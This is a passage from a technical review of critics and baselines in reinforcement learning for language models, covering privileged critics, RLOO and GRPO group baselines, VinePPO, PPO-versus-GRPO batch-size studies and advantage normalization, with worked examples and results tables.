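The choice of pretraining data may matter as well as the amount. VC-PPO pretrains its critic on responses from the initial policy, but long responses from a weak policy are nearly always wrong. When Shen and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model, only 5% of the initial policy's responses over 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% late in training. A critic pretrained on the early responses could learn that length predicts failure, which stops being true as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues therefore mixed responses from policies of different strengths.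 The resulting critic was more accurate early in training and led to a better final policy than a critic pretrained on the initial policy's responses, but the two datasets also differed in size.

They also found that the new value head produced over 99% of the critic's squared gradient norm in the first ten updates, although it had only 2,048 weights. A limit on the total gradient then shrinks the updates to the rest of the network. Reducing the scale of the head's initial weights from 0.01 to about 0.0005 lowered the early loss from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Starting the head at zero worked almost as well. Raising the gradient limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5% but left the final loss at 0.20.

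The rest of the S3AC recipe is close to SAO's, with frozen attention layers, Monte Carlo targets and two critic passes for each policy pass. With several responses per prompt, S3AC averaged 80.5% on seven tests for the 35-billion-parameter model, against 76.4% for an improved GRPO. About 1.5 points of that lead came from using the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty. Without this selection, S3AC averaged 87.3% on five tests for the 397-billion-parameter model, against 85.1% for GRPO. Each policy update took 27% to 40% longer than with GRPO. Shen and colleagues did not systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds.

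## Giving the value function information hidden from the policy

Better starting weights, targets and training schedules all improve a critic that reads the same text as the policy. A critic can also read information that the policy will never have in use, because the critic is discarded after training. Researchers call such a critic asymmetric or privileged.

### Asymmetric critics in control

In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017), Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and move a block. The policy received camera images, because a real robot would have only those, while the critic received the exact positions and velocities of the joints and block from the simulator. A critic learns faster from a short list of exact numbers than from pixels, and its better predictions then improve the policy. The idea works with any method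 that trains a policy and a critic, although this paper did not use PPO.

OpenAI gave the value function information hidden from the policy when it used PPO to train Dactyl, a robot hand. According to *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, the policy received 22 numbers describing the positions of the fingertips and the object, and the rotation still needed. The value network received 85, including the joints' angles and speeds and the object's speed and spin. The simulator supplies all of these without noise, whereas the real hand's joint sensors are noisy and hard to calibrate.

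In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, each agent acted on what it could see, while its critic received the full game state, including objects and players hidden from the agent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, also gave its critic hidden game state during training, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* cites AlphaStar as a precedent for language models. Robotics researchers still use these asymmetric critics. For example, *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) uses one to train drones that rely on cameras.

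A critic that receives the simulator state instead of the policy's observations can fail to credit the policy for gathering information. Suppose a robot must read a sign to find out which of two doors leads to the goal. The simulator state already contains the right door, so a critic that receives only this state would predict the same return before and after the robot reads the sign. With lambda at 0, reading the sign would earn no credit. Giving the critic both the state and the history of what the policy has observed keeps the policy gradient unbiased. Language-model critics already receive this history, because they read the partial response along with any hidden information.

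Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, also point out that little was hidden from the policy in Pinto and colleagues' tasks. Each image showed the whole workspace, so the critic's extra input was mostly the same information in a more convenient form. Similarly, the answer to a mathematics problem is a more convenient form of information already in the problem.

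### Which inputs leave the gradient unbiased

Let $s$ be everything the policy can condition on and $z$ the hidden information. In state $s$, a baseline $b(s,z)$ contributes on average

$$\sum_z p(z \mid s)\, b(s,z) \sum_a p(a \mid s,z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

to the policy gradient. If $p(a \mid s,z) = \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the inner sum is zero, as it is for an ordinary baseline. So it is enough that, given the state, the hidden information is independent of the current action.

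A reference answer passes this test because it is fixed before the model writes anything, and the policy draws each token from probabilities that depend only on the prompt and the text so far. A good policy is likely to choose tokens that lead to the answer, but the prompt and the text so far already determine those probabilities. Other responses to the same prompt (siblings) and their rewards also pass, because the model samples those responses independently.

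Giving the critic the reward of the response it is evaluating does not work. In the earlier example, two equally likely answers have rewards of 11 and 10, and the true gradient is +0.25. A critic that receives the reward can predict it perfectly, so the advantage is always zero and the policy learns nothing. Giving the critic later feedback on the response fails for the same reason. A compiler error depends on the code that caused it, so the critic must not use the error when it evaluates the tokens of that code. Once the error message is in the conversation, the policy can read it too, and the critic can use it to evaluate later tokens.

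This argument applies only when the critic is used as a baseline, so giving the critic hidden information does not remove the bias that a lambda below 1 can introduce.

Another way to use hidden information is self-distillation, which gives the information to a copy of the model and trains the policy to match the copy's token probabilities. Unlike a critic, the copy can use feedback on the finished response. But Venkatraman and colleagues explain that self-distillation also changes the objective, and that the copy may favor reasoning the policy cannot reproduce without the hidden information.

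### Answers and solved puzzles

Early RLHF critics received only the prompt and the partial response, and often little else was available. Training on verifiable rewards, however, usually requires a known correct answer for each prompt. *ReDiPPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) pointed out that PPO systems used this answer to compute the reward but did not give it to the critic, which had to predict the reward.

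The following month, Venkatraman and colleagues tested privileged critics on tasks including Reasoning Gym's automatically generated puzzles, CodeIO, and a version of Sudoku in which the model fills in one cell per turn. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output from its input, or a possible input from its output. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three ways, using a privileged critic, an ordinary critic, or the group's average reward as the baseline.

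| Task | Extra input to the critic | Responses per prompt | Final training reward, highest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 1 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic |
| Reasoning Gym | Correct answer | 8 | Privileged critic, ordinary critic, group average |
| CodeIO | The other three responses and their rewards | 4 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |
| Sudoku | Solved grid | 4 | Privileged critic, group average, ordinary critic |

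Hidden information helped most in Sudoku and least in Reasoning Gym with eight responses, and the improvements in explained variance were also largest and smallest in those two settings. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic has to solve much of a Sudoku to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, while a critic given the solution only has to compare the grid with it. Because lambda was 1 throughout, the hidden information could affect the policy only by making the gradient less noisy.

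The comparison between the two critics is fair because they had identical settings and hardware, but the comparison with group averages is less fair because the runs with a critic used two additional eight-GPU machines. All the results are training rewards from two or three random seeds, not scores on separate tests.

On Reasoning Gym, lowering the policy's lambda from 1 to 0.999888 also clearly raised rewards for both kinds of critic. At this setting, the final reward keeps about 40% of its weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response.

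### Mixing the critic with the group average

The ordinary critic did worse than the group average on two of the three tasks, probably in part because it had only 20 updates of warm-up. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore also propose TETHER, which mixes the two baselines:

$$b = (1-\rho)\, \bar R_\text{others} + \rho\, V(s),$$

where $\bar R_\text{others}$ is the average reward of the other responses to the prompt. Training starts with $\rho$ at 0, which ignores the critic. After each batch, the program finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the batch's rewards best, by least squares:

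$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum (R - \bar R_\text{others})(V - \bar R_\text{others})}{\sum (V - \bar R_\text{others})^2}.$$

Suppose two responses to different prompts each have a group average of 0.6. The first succeeds and the second fails, and the critic predicts 0.9 for the first and 0.7 for the second. The numerator is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so $\hat\rho$ is 0.6. The mixed baselines are 0.78 and 0.66. Their total squared error is 0.484, compared with 0.52 for the group average and 0.50 for the critic.

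Each update moves $\rho$ only 5% of the way toward the new estimate, and the updated value is used for the next batch. Using it on the same batch would make each response's baseline depend on that response's own reward, which would violate the independence condition.

TETHER used an ordinary critic in these tests, and it did better than that critic used alone on all four tasks: Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and formal proofs in Lean. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and the proofs, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. Oddly, $\rho$ rose highest on Sudoku, where the critic alone had done worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually becomes accurate on Sudoku, but that relying on it too early does damage that later training can't easily undo.

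### Mixed results in mathematics

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* tested a critic that sees reference answers hidden from the policy, using two sets of mathematics problems. On the small set of 1,460 problems, this critic had higher explained variance, and the policy's training reward rose faster. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME also rose faster at first, but it peaked earlier and then declined. This is probably because the better advantages helped the policy fit the few training problems sooner, and further training on them then hurt its performance elsewhere. The policy could not have copied the answers, since it never received them.

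Giving the value function the answer sped up training on the 40,300-problem dataset and improved AIME accuracy. Giving it official solutions helped modestly, although only about 7,300 of the problems had one.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 4 or 7 billion parameters and found that giving the critic the answer raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 0.6 to 1.1 points over PPO with an ordinary critic. The full ReDiPPO method, which also gives more weight to tokens where the privileged and ordinary critics disagree, gained 1.2 to 2.4 points. Giving the critic a full solution worked slightly worse than giving it only the answer, with accuracy on the 2024 AIME of 58.5% for the solution and 59.6% for the answer in one run of each. The solution helped the critic recognize correct responses from their middle portions, while the answer helped more near the end. Zhang and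 colleagues suggest that a critic with one worked solution may undervalue correct responses that take another route.

Wei and colleagues gave the critic both the answer and a solution, and found almost no benefit. At the last token of a response, this critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. But the trained models' accuracy on held-out problems differed by at most 0.9 points at any batch size, and their average over five other tests by at most 0.3. The two critics predicted rewards about equally well near the start of a response. The improvement came late, when the model may already have made the decisions that determine whether the answer is right.

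In robotics, the hidden input may be something the policy cannot measure, such as how fast an object is spinning. In mathematics, it can be the answer, which the problem already determines. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* notes that revealing the answer therefore leaves the ideal value function unchanged and only makes it easier to learn. The benefit should be small when the critic can judge a partial solution without the answer, and large when judging one requires solving the problem, as in Sudoku.

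### Tasks without a reference answer

A request for a poem or advice has no reference answer, but it sometimes comes with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge uses to score responses. When *Best Practice Critic Optimization* gave the critic these rubrics, explained variance rose but the policy did no better, possibly because the task was fairly easy. In ordinary RLHF, with a learned reward model, there may be no rubric either. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their method works without a unique, checkable answer.

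Sibling responses are available whenever the model answers each prompt several times, and using them requires only their rewards, which training already computes. In the CodeIO experiment, a critic that had done worse than the group average did better than it once given sibling responses.

Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, studied siblings in more detail. Their method, πPPO, shows the critic one correct and one incorrect sibling, labeled as such. If all the siblings have the same outcome, it shows two of them, plus the reference answer if they are all wrong. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics tests.

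| Extra input to the critic | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| Correct final answer only | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Siblings without labels | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Labeled siblings with the same outcome | 43.6 | 48.6 |
| One correct and one incorrect sibling, labeled | 50.3 | 51.6 |

DAPO, the best of the other methods tested, scored 46.2% and 49.3%. The gain depended on both the contrast and the labels, which suggests that the critic learned to compare a partial response with a successful and a failed attempt. On two tests outside mathematics, πPPO scored about the same as GRPO and DAPO.

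πPPO also worked with much smaller critics. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic gave the 4-billion-parameter policy 47.8%, still above DAPO. This saves memory, though the critic has to read the siblings as well as the response it is evaluating.

Sibling responses to the same prompt can reduce the work the critic has to do, as a reference answer does, and give it information about how the current policy tends to succeed or fail. Liang, Tang and colleagues argue that siblings help by reducing the uncertainty that remains when a critic sees only the partial response. For a fixed policy this cannot be the reason, because the siblings are independent of how the current response will continue.

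A critic that uses siblings cannot evaluate a response until the others are finished, so training loses the main advantage of methods such as SAO, which use each response as soon as it is ready. Stored responses from earlier passes over the data might avoid the wait. πPPO already uses them to pretrain its critic, but not while it trains the policy. When every attempt fails, siblings also provide little information about how to succeed, so πPPO uses the reference answer instead. Open-ended tasks have no reference answer, and the experiments with siblings cover only mathematics and code prediction, where a program can check every response.

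## Replacing the value function with group averages

GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) avoid the critic by computing a baseline from several responses to the same prompt. RLOO extends REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from 1992. In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues found that critic-free methods dominate language-model training. However, such methods have mostly done worse than PPO on long control tasks.

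### The leave-one-out baseline and the group mean

Suppose the policy writes $K$ responses to one prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^\text{RLOO} = R_i - b_i.$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this baseline to RLHF and credited it to *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool and colleagues, 2019). Its appeal is that every response supplies training data and also helps form the baseline for the others. The baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the policy samples the other responses independently of response $i$.

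GRPO subtracts the average of all $K$ rewards, including $R_i$ itself. That average is a weighted sum of $R_i$ and the leave-one-out baseline:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{K} R_i + \frac{K-1}{K}\, b_i.$$

Subtracting it from $R_i$ gives

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\, R_i - \frac{K-1}{K}\, b_i = \frac{K-1}{K}\, A_i^\text{RLOO}.$$

If one of four responses is correct, RLOO gives that response an advantage of 1 and each of the others −1/3. GRPO's centered rewards are 0.75 and −0.25, three-quarters of the RLOO values.

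GRPO's gradient estimate is biased because its baseline includes $R_i$, which breaks the independence condition. But Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the bias only rescales the advantages. The expected gradient points in the right direction but has $(K-1)/K$ of the right length, or 94% with 16 responses. An optimizer such as Adam largely cancels this constant factor. GRPO as first published also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which does change how much each prompt counts.

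RLOO and GRPO differ more in how they use the advantage than in how they compute it. GRPO keeps PPO's per-token probability ratios and clipping, while RLOO treats the whole response as a single action and uses neither.

A few responses are enough for a usable baseline. If rewards for a prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, the leave-one-out advantage has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/(K-1)$, because $R_i$ and $b_i$ are independent. This is twice the variance an exact baseline for the prompt would give with two responses, but only 7% more with 16.

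A bigger problem arises when every response in a group earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of 16-response groups contain no correct response and contribute nothing to the policy gradient. PPO can still learn from those responses, because the critic's predictions differ from token to token.

### Credit within a response

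A group average estimates the value of the prompt but not of any later point in the response. In the earlier example, the model solves 17 × 6 correctly 30% of the time. Suppose a response gets both partial products right, which raises its chance of success to 0.9, but then adds them incorrectly. With an accurate critic, the advantages of the correct steps add up to +0.6 and the mistake gets −0.9. With a group average of 0.3, every token gets −0.3, so the update makes the correct steps less likely too.

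Over many responses this evens out, because the same correct steps also appear in successful responses, where they get +0.7. Giving every token in a response the same advantage therefore makes the gradient noisier but doesn't bias it, so training needs more samples.

In return, there is no critic to pretrain, keep in step with the policy, or hold in memory, where it can take up nearly half of the total. There is also no need to choose a lambda or decide whether to trust the critic's predictions, because the advantages are computed without them.

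### Returning to the same starting point

Sampling a group of responses only requires giving the model the same prompt $K$ times. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) adds that restarting from partway through a response is just as easy.

Exact resets are rare in control. Gymnasium, a widely used library of control tasks, only resets an episode to its beginning, and the starting position usually varies between resets. With a physical robot, someone would have to put the robot and every object back exactly where they were. Some simulators can restore a saved state. "Trust Region Policy Optimization" (2015) included a "vine" variant of TRPO that ran several continuations from one state, and noted that this variant works only where such resets are possible.

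A robot may visit a given state only once, which leaves no group of returns to average. A learned value function avoids this problem by using experience from similar states to predict the return from a new one.

### The case for dropping the critic

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that PPO's critic reduces gradient noise that RLHF hardly has. In control, a policy with random initial weights produces very noisy gradients, so accepting some bias from a critic to reduce the noise can be worthwhile. Pretraining concentrates a language model's probability on a few tokens, so they expected its gradients to be far less noisy and the critic's bias to do more harm than good. They also saw no need to estimate the value of partial responses when only finished ones receive a reward.

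To test the first point, they trained Llama-7B on dialogue using PPO with lambdas of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward increased with lambda and was highest at 1, where PPO does no bootstrapping.

They then compared complete methods on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. GPT-4 judged each response against a reference response from the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
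|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Critic, with GAE | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient | Critic, lambda 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE | Average of all past rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | The other response | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | The other three | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The second and third rows are the most informative about critics. REINFORCE used a single running average for all prompts and still did slightly better than a learned baseline that could evaluate each token. RLOO did better still, although it requires more sampling.

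PPO's results are less reliable. On dialogue with Llama-7B, its responses averaged about 16 tokens, compared with 39 for the plain policy gradient and 61 for RLOO with four responses per prompt. Answers that short probably mean training went wrong, so PPO's 32-point deficit is weak evidence against well-tuned PPO. The responses from all three methods were short, and GPT-4 judged them in place of humans.

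*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in the same month, February 2024. The paper argues that a critic adds computation and is hard to train on a single final reward, and that group averages suit reward models, which learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. GRPO with 64 responses per question raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems (MATH). These figures compare the model before and after GRPO, so they don't show whether GRPO outperforms PPO.

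A year later, DeepSeek used GRPO on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company trained from a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. All the tokens in a response shared one advantage, so large gains in long reasoning evidently do not require credit for individual reasoning steps.

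According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1. The developers' reasons were memory, simplicity and unreliable value estimates.

### How well critics rank partial solutions

Kazemnejad and colleagues supplied much of the evidence that value estimates were unreliable. After an extensive search for good PPO settings, they trained two math language models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH. To find the true value of a partial solution, they sampled 256 continuations from it and counted how many reached the right answer. They compared these values with the critic's predictions for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH.

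At best, about 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising and vice versa, and its errors grew as solutions got longer. In another test, the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did so hardly more often than the 20% expected by chance.

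These critics looked well trained by the usual measure, with explained variance between 0.7 and 0.9. Both results can hold because problems differ in difficulty. A critic that predicts which problems are hard can explain most of the variation in rewards even if it cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones within a solution. Such a critic adds little to a group average, which also reflects the problem's difficulty.

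Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, found a similar pattern early in responses, but their critic did much better later. They trained it for 800 steps of PPO on about 560,000 scored responses, then measured how often it ranked a correct response above an incorrect one. When the responses could come from different problems, it ranked about 96% of pairs correctly after seeing 256 tokens of each. When both were attempts at the same problem, its accuracy started near chance (50%) and reached 84% at 4,096 tokens. A critic can learn to judge partial solutions, but this one needed to see much of the reasoning first. Some of the early failure may be unavoidable, since two attempts may not yet differ in any way that matters.

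Kazemnejad and colleagues did not conclude that credit within a response is useless. Their method, VinePPO, keeps the rest of PPO but replaces the critic with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes nine continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate $\hat V$. All tokens in the step share the advantage

$$\hat A = \hat V(\text{after the step}) - \hat V(\text{before the step}).$$

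The extra continuations serve only to estimate values, and the policy does not train on them.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets. Its iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. Even so, it matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger one. Since PPO and VinePPO differed only in their value estimates, better credit for individual steps helped. Long reasoning would require much more computation, because a solution with ten steps already needs about 90 extra continuations.

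Kazemnejad and colleagues also explain why control researchers had different priorities. A policy that starts out random has much to learn, so computation is usually better used to gather more experience than to perfect each update. Careful updates are more worthwhile for a language model because it starts out capable.

### Group baselines on control tasks

*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether group averages could also work for robots, using five standard control tasks with ten random seeds per setting and a million time steps per run. It compared PPO with versions that kept the clipping but removed the critic. One version had no baseline, while others used a random number, a moving average of returns or the average of the current batch. The GRPO version also divided by the standard deviation.

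PPO clearly outperformed every critic-free version on four tasks. The exception was CartPole, a short task on which PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. The critic-free versions performed similarly, so GRPO's baseline did about as well as simpler ones.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, none of the critic-free versions learned with a discount factor of 1, and GRPO did best with a discount of about 0.9. De Oliveira and colleagues attribute this to the lack of early termination. In tasks that end when the agent falls over or reaches a goal, total returns separate good attempts from bad ones. Every HalfCheetah episode runs for its full length, so the effect of any one action is hard to see in the total.

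HalfCheetah also gives a reward at every step, so a single score per episode discards information about when the rewards arrived. This loss doesn't occur with a text response that receives only one reward, at the end.

The comparison is not a clean test of GRPO. The episodes in a group came from parallel environments with different starting states, so their average return does not estimate the value of any particular starting state. This may explain the odd result that groups of 8 generally did better than groups of 16, 32 or 64.

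PPO also updated more often than GRPO because it collected 128 steps from each of eight environments before each round of updates, while GRPO waited for complete episodes. With 1,000-step episodes, a million steps allow about 980 rounds for PPO and 125 for GRPO. In a separate test, PPO needed bootstrapped short rollouts to do well on HalfCheetah, so its advantage over GRPO may come from bootstrapping and frequent updates as much as from a better baseline.

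### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues published *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a more controlled comparison of the two methods based on more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. It varied the batch size, which earlier studies had typically kept fixed, as well as the length of the task and PPO's reliance on its critic.

| | Control | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
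|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Two layers of 64 units | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Maximum length | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 64 turns and 65,536 tokens |
| Episodes per update | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Number of updates | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Training seeds | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks were HalfCheetah and Pendulum. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. Both tasks gave all their reward at the end, as text tasks do. Terminal agents complete tasks by typing commands, and hidden tests check the result.

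GRPO normally used groups of 16 episodes from the same prompt or starting state, which avoided the mixed groups in the earlier study. PPO used one episode per prompt. Both methods used the same policy objective and total number of episodes per update. PPO used length-adaptive lambda with an alpha of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, where a lower alpha means more bootstrapping.

#### Noise and alignment

Wei and colleagues describe each method's gradient estimate with two numbers. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true policy gradient, so a value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of a single-episode estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is approximately

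$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

Larger batches reduce the noise term $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. A critic can lower the noise scale, but bootstrapping from an imperfect critic also lowers alignment. GRPO without division by the standard deviation has an alignment of 1, because the factor $(K-1)/K$ doesn't change the gradient's direction.

Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1,000, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 4,000. The expected cosines are then:

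| Batch size | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

When GRPO's alignment is 1, setting the two expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - \nu_P}{1 - c_P^2}.$$

Here $c_P$ is PPO's alignment, and $\nu_P$ and $\nu_G$ are the noise scales of PPO and GRPO. In this example, $B^*$ is about 11,800.

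Longer tasks should push this point higher. Without a critic, the gradient estimate for an episode is the final reward times a sum with one term per action. The terms are uncorrelated, so the variance of the sum grows in proportion to the number of actions, while the reward stays between 0 and 1. This gives only an upper limit on the noise.

The researchers tested this account on the control tasks, where about two million episodes gave a nearly exact policy gradient. On HalfCheetah, the formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. PPO always had lower alignment than GRPO there, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200.

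#### Training results

On the control tasks, PPO led at the smallest batch sizes in every setting except Pendulum with 5 actions. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook PPO with an alpha of 0.1 at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, 256 with 25 and 65,536 with 200. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. PPO led the other three, all on HalfCheetah with an alpha of 0.5 or 1.5 and at least 25 actions. A critic thus kept its advantage on the harder, longer control tasks even when GRPO's groups shared a starting state.

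The language-model results followed the same pattern. The table shows average test scores, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal-agent benchmarks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, alpha 0.1 | PPO, alpha 0.5 | PPO, alpha 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
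| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal agents | 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal agents | 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal agents | 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

At the largest batch sizes, GRPO beat only the version of PPO that bootstrapped heavily, and it tied with the others. The smallest batch size put GRPO at a further disadvantage. A batch of four mathematics responses contained two groups of two, and the untrained model solved about 15% of problems. At that rate, more than half of the first batches would give GRPO nothing to learn from, because neither group would contain both a correct and an incorrect response.

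These results help explain why different teams reached different conclusions about critics. *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 responses per update and *DeepSeekMath* had a batch size of 1,024, both in the range where GRPO caught up on mathematics. SAO, whose critic gave it an advantage over GRPO, used 128. The models and response lengths differ too much to identify a single threshold.

#### Computing cost

A critic adds computation to each update but can reduce the number of responses needed. For terminal agents, PPO with an alpha of 0.5 and a batch size of 128 did about as well as GRPO with a batch size of 512. Wei and colleagues estimate that PPO used 91 GPU-hours and GRPO 342. The PPO figure excludes critic pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the PPO runs. Counting all of it toward this run would bring PPO to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

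With a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO using 18% to 29% less computation. These estimates exclude the processors that run the agents' commands. Including them would increase the estimated computation for large batches and so favor whichever method needs fewer episodes.

#### Limits of the comparison

Every run had a fixed number of updates, and the policy's learning rate was the same at every batch size. The study therefore does not test whether GRPO with small batches would catch up if it trained for longer or with a different learning rate. Each language-model task used only one starting model, so the effects of policy and critic size are also unknown.

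The terminal-agent results are the least certain because each setting had one training seed. The reported error margins come from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they do not measure how much results might differ between training runs.

In the PPO runs, the critic also received information hidden from the policy. This made little difference in mathematics. For terminal agents, the hidden information was the grading tests and the target state, and Wei and colleagues report no run in which the critic lacked them. PPO's lead of up to 5.9 points on those tasks may therefore depend partly on the critic's access to the tests.

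## Advantage normalization

PPO and GRPO compute advantages differently, but programs for both usually rescale them before updating the policy. They take a set of advantages, subtract the mean $\mu_A$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_A$:

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{A_t - \mu_A}{\sigma_A + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This step is called advantage normalization, or whitening. Baselines applies it to each minibatch. Language-model programs apply it to a minibatch, a whole batch or the responses to a single prompt, and the choice affects which responses influence the policy most.

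### Different reward scales in control

Suppose typical advantages are 2 and −2 in one robot task and 200 and −200 in another. With plain gradient steps and the same learning rate, the second policy would move 100 times as far. Normalization turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so one learning rate can suit both tasks. It can also suit both the early and late stages of a single task, such as learning to run, where the robot's rewards become much larger as it improves.

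The mean and standard deviation of the advantages in a small minibatch are noisy. With 64 steps, a common minibatch size for simulated robots, the standard deviation is typically off by about 9% if the advantages follow a normal distribution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this noise as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages per minibatch made little difference on their five simulated robots, but normalizing observations was crucial on all of them except Hopper. They don't explain why advantage normalization had so little effect. The Adam optimizer is probably part of the reason, since multiplying every advantage by 100 hardly changes the size of Adam's steps.

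The scale of the advantages still matters when the loss has other terms. For example, doubling the advantages halves the relative weight of an entropy bonus. The robot study's default configuration had no entropy bonus.

### Whitening over response tokens

OpenAI's 2019 language-model code kept advantage normalization. Hugging Face documents that the code's whitening function pools the advantages of all response tokens in a minibatch and gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In Hugging Face's reproduction, the minibatch was the whole batch of 512 responses with 24 tokens each, so the function normalized 12,288 advantages together.

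The function did not need to handle padding, because the model always wrote 24 tokens, even after an end-of-sequence token. OpenAI's later summarization code stops at that token, so responses differ in length, and the shorter ones need padding for the batch to be stored as a rectangular array.

The mean and standard deviation used to normalize advantages must exclude padding. If half the real advantages in a minibatch are 1 and half are 3, whitening should turn them into −1 and 1. But if the calculation also includes an equal number of padding positions as zeros, the mean falls from 2 to 1 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.22. The real advantages then become 0 and 1.63, and PPO no longer makes the worse tokens less likely. The error also depends on the length of the longest response in the minibatch, because that determines how much padding the others need.

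Even with correct masking, pooling tokens gives long responses more influence on the statistics. For example, if a correct response has 100 tokens with an advantage of 0.5 each and a wrong one has 900 tokens with −0.5 each, whitening over tokens gives advantages of 3 and −0.33, while whitening over responses gives 1 and −1. *Magistral* (2025), which describes Mistral AI's first reasoning model, computes the statistics over responses.

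### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

GRPO applies the same formula to a much smaller set, the rewards of the responses to one prompt. If a fraction $p$ of the responses in a group succeed, the standard deviation of rewards of 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the advantages are

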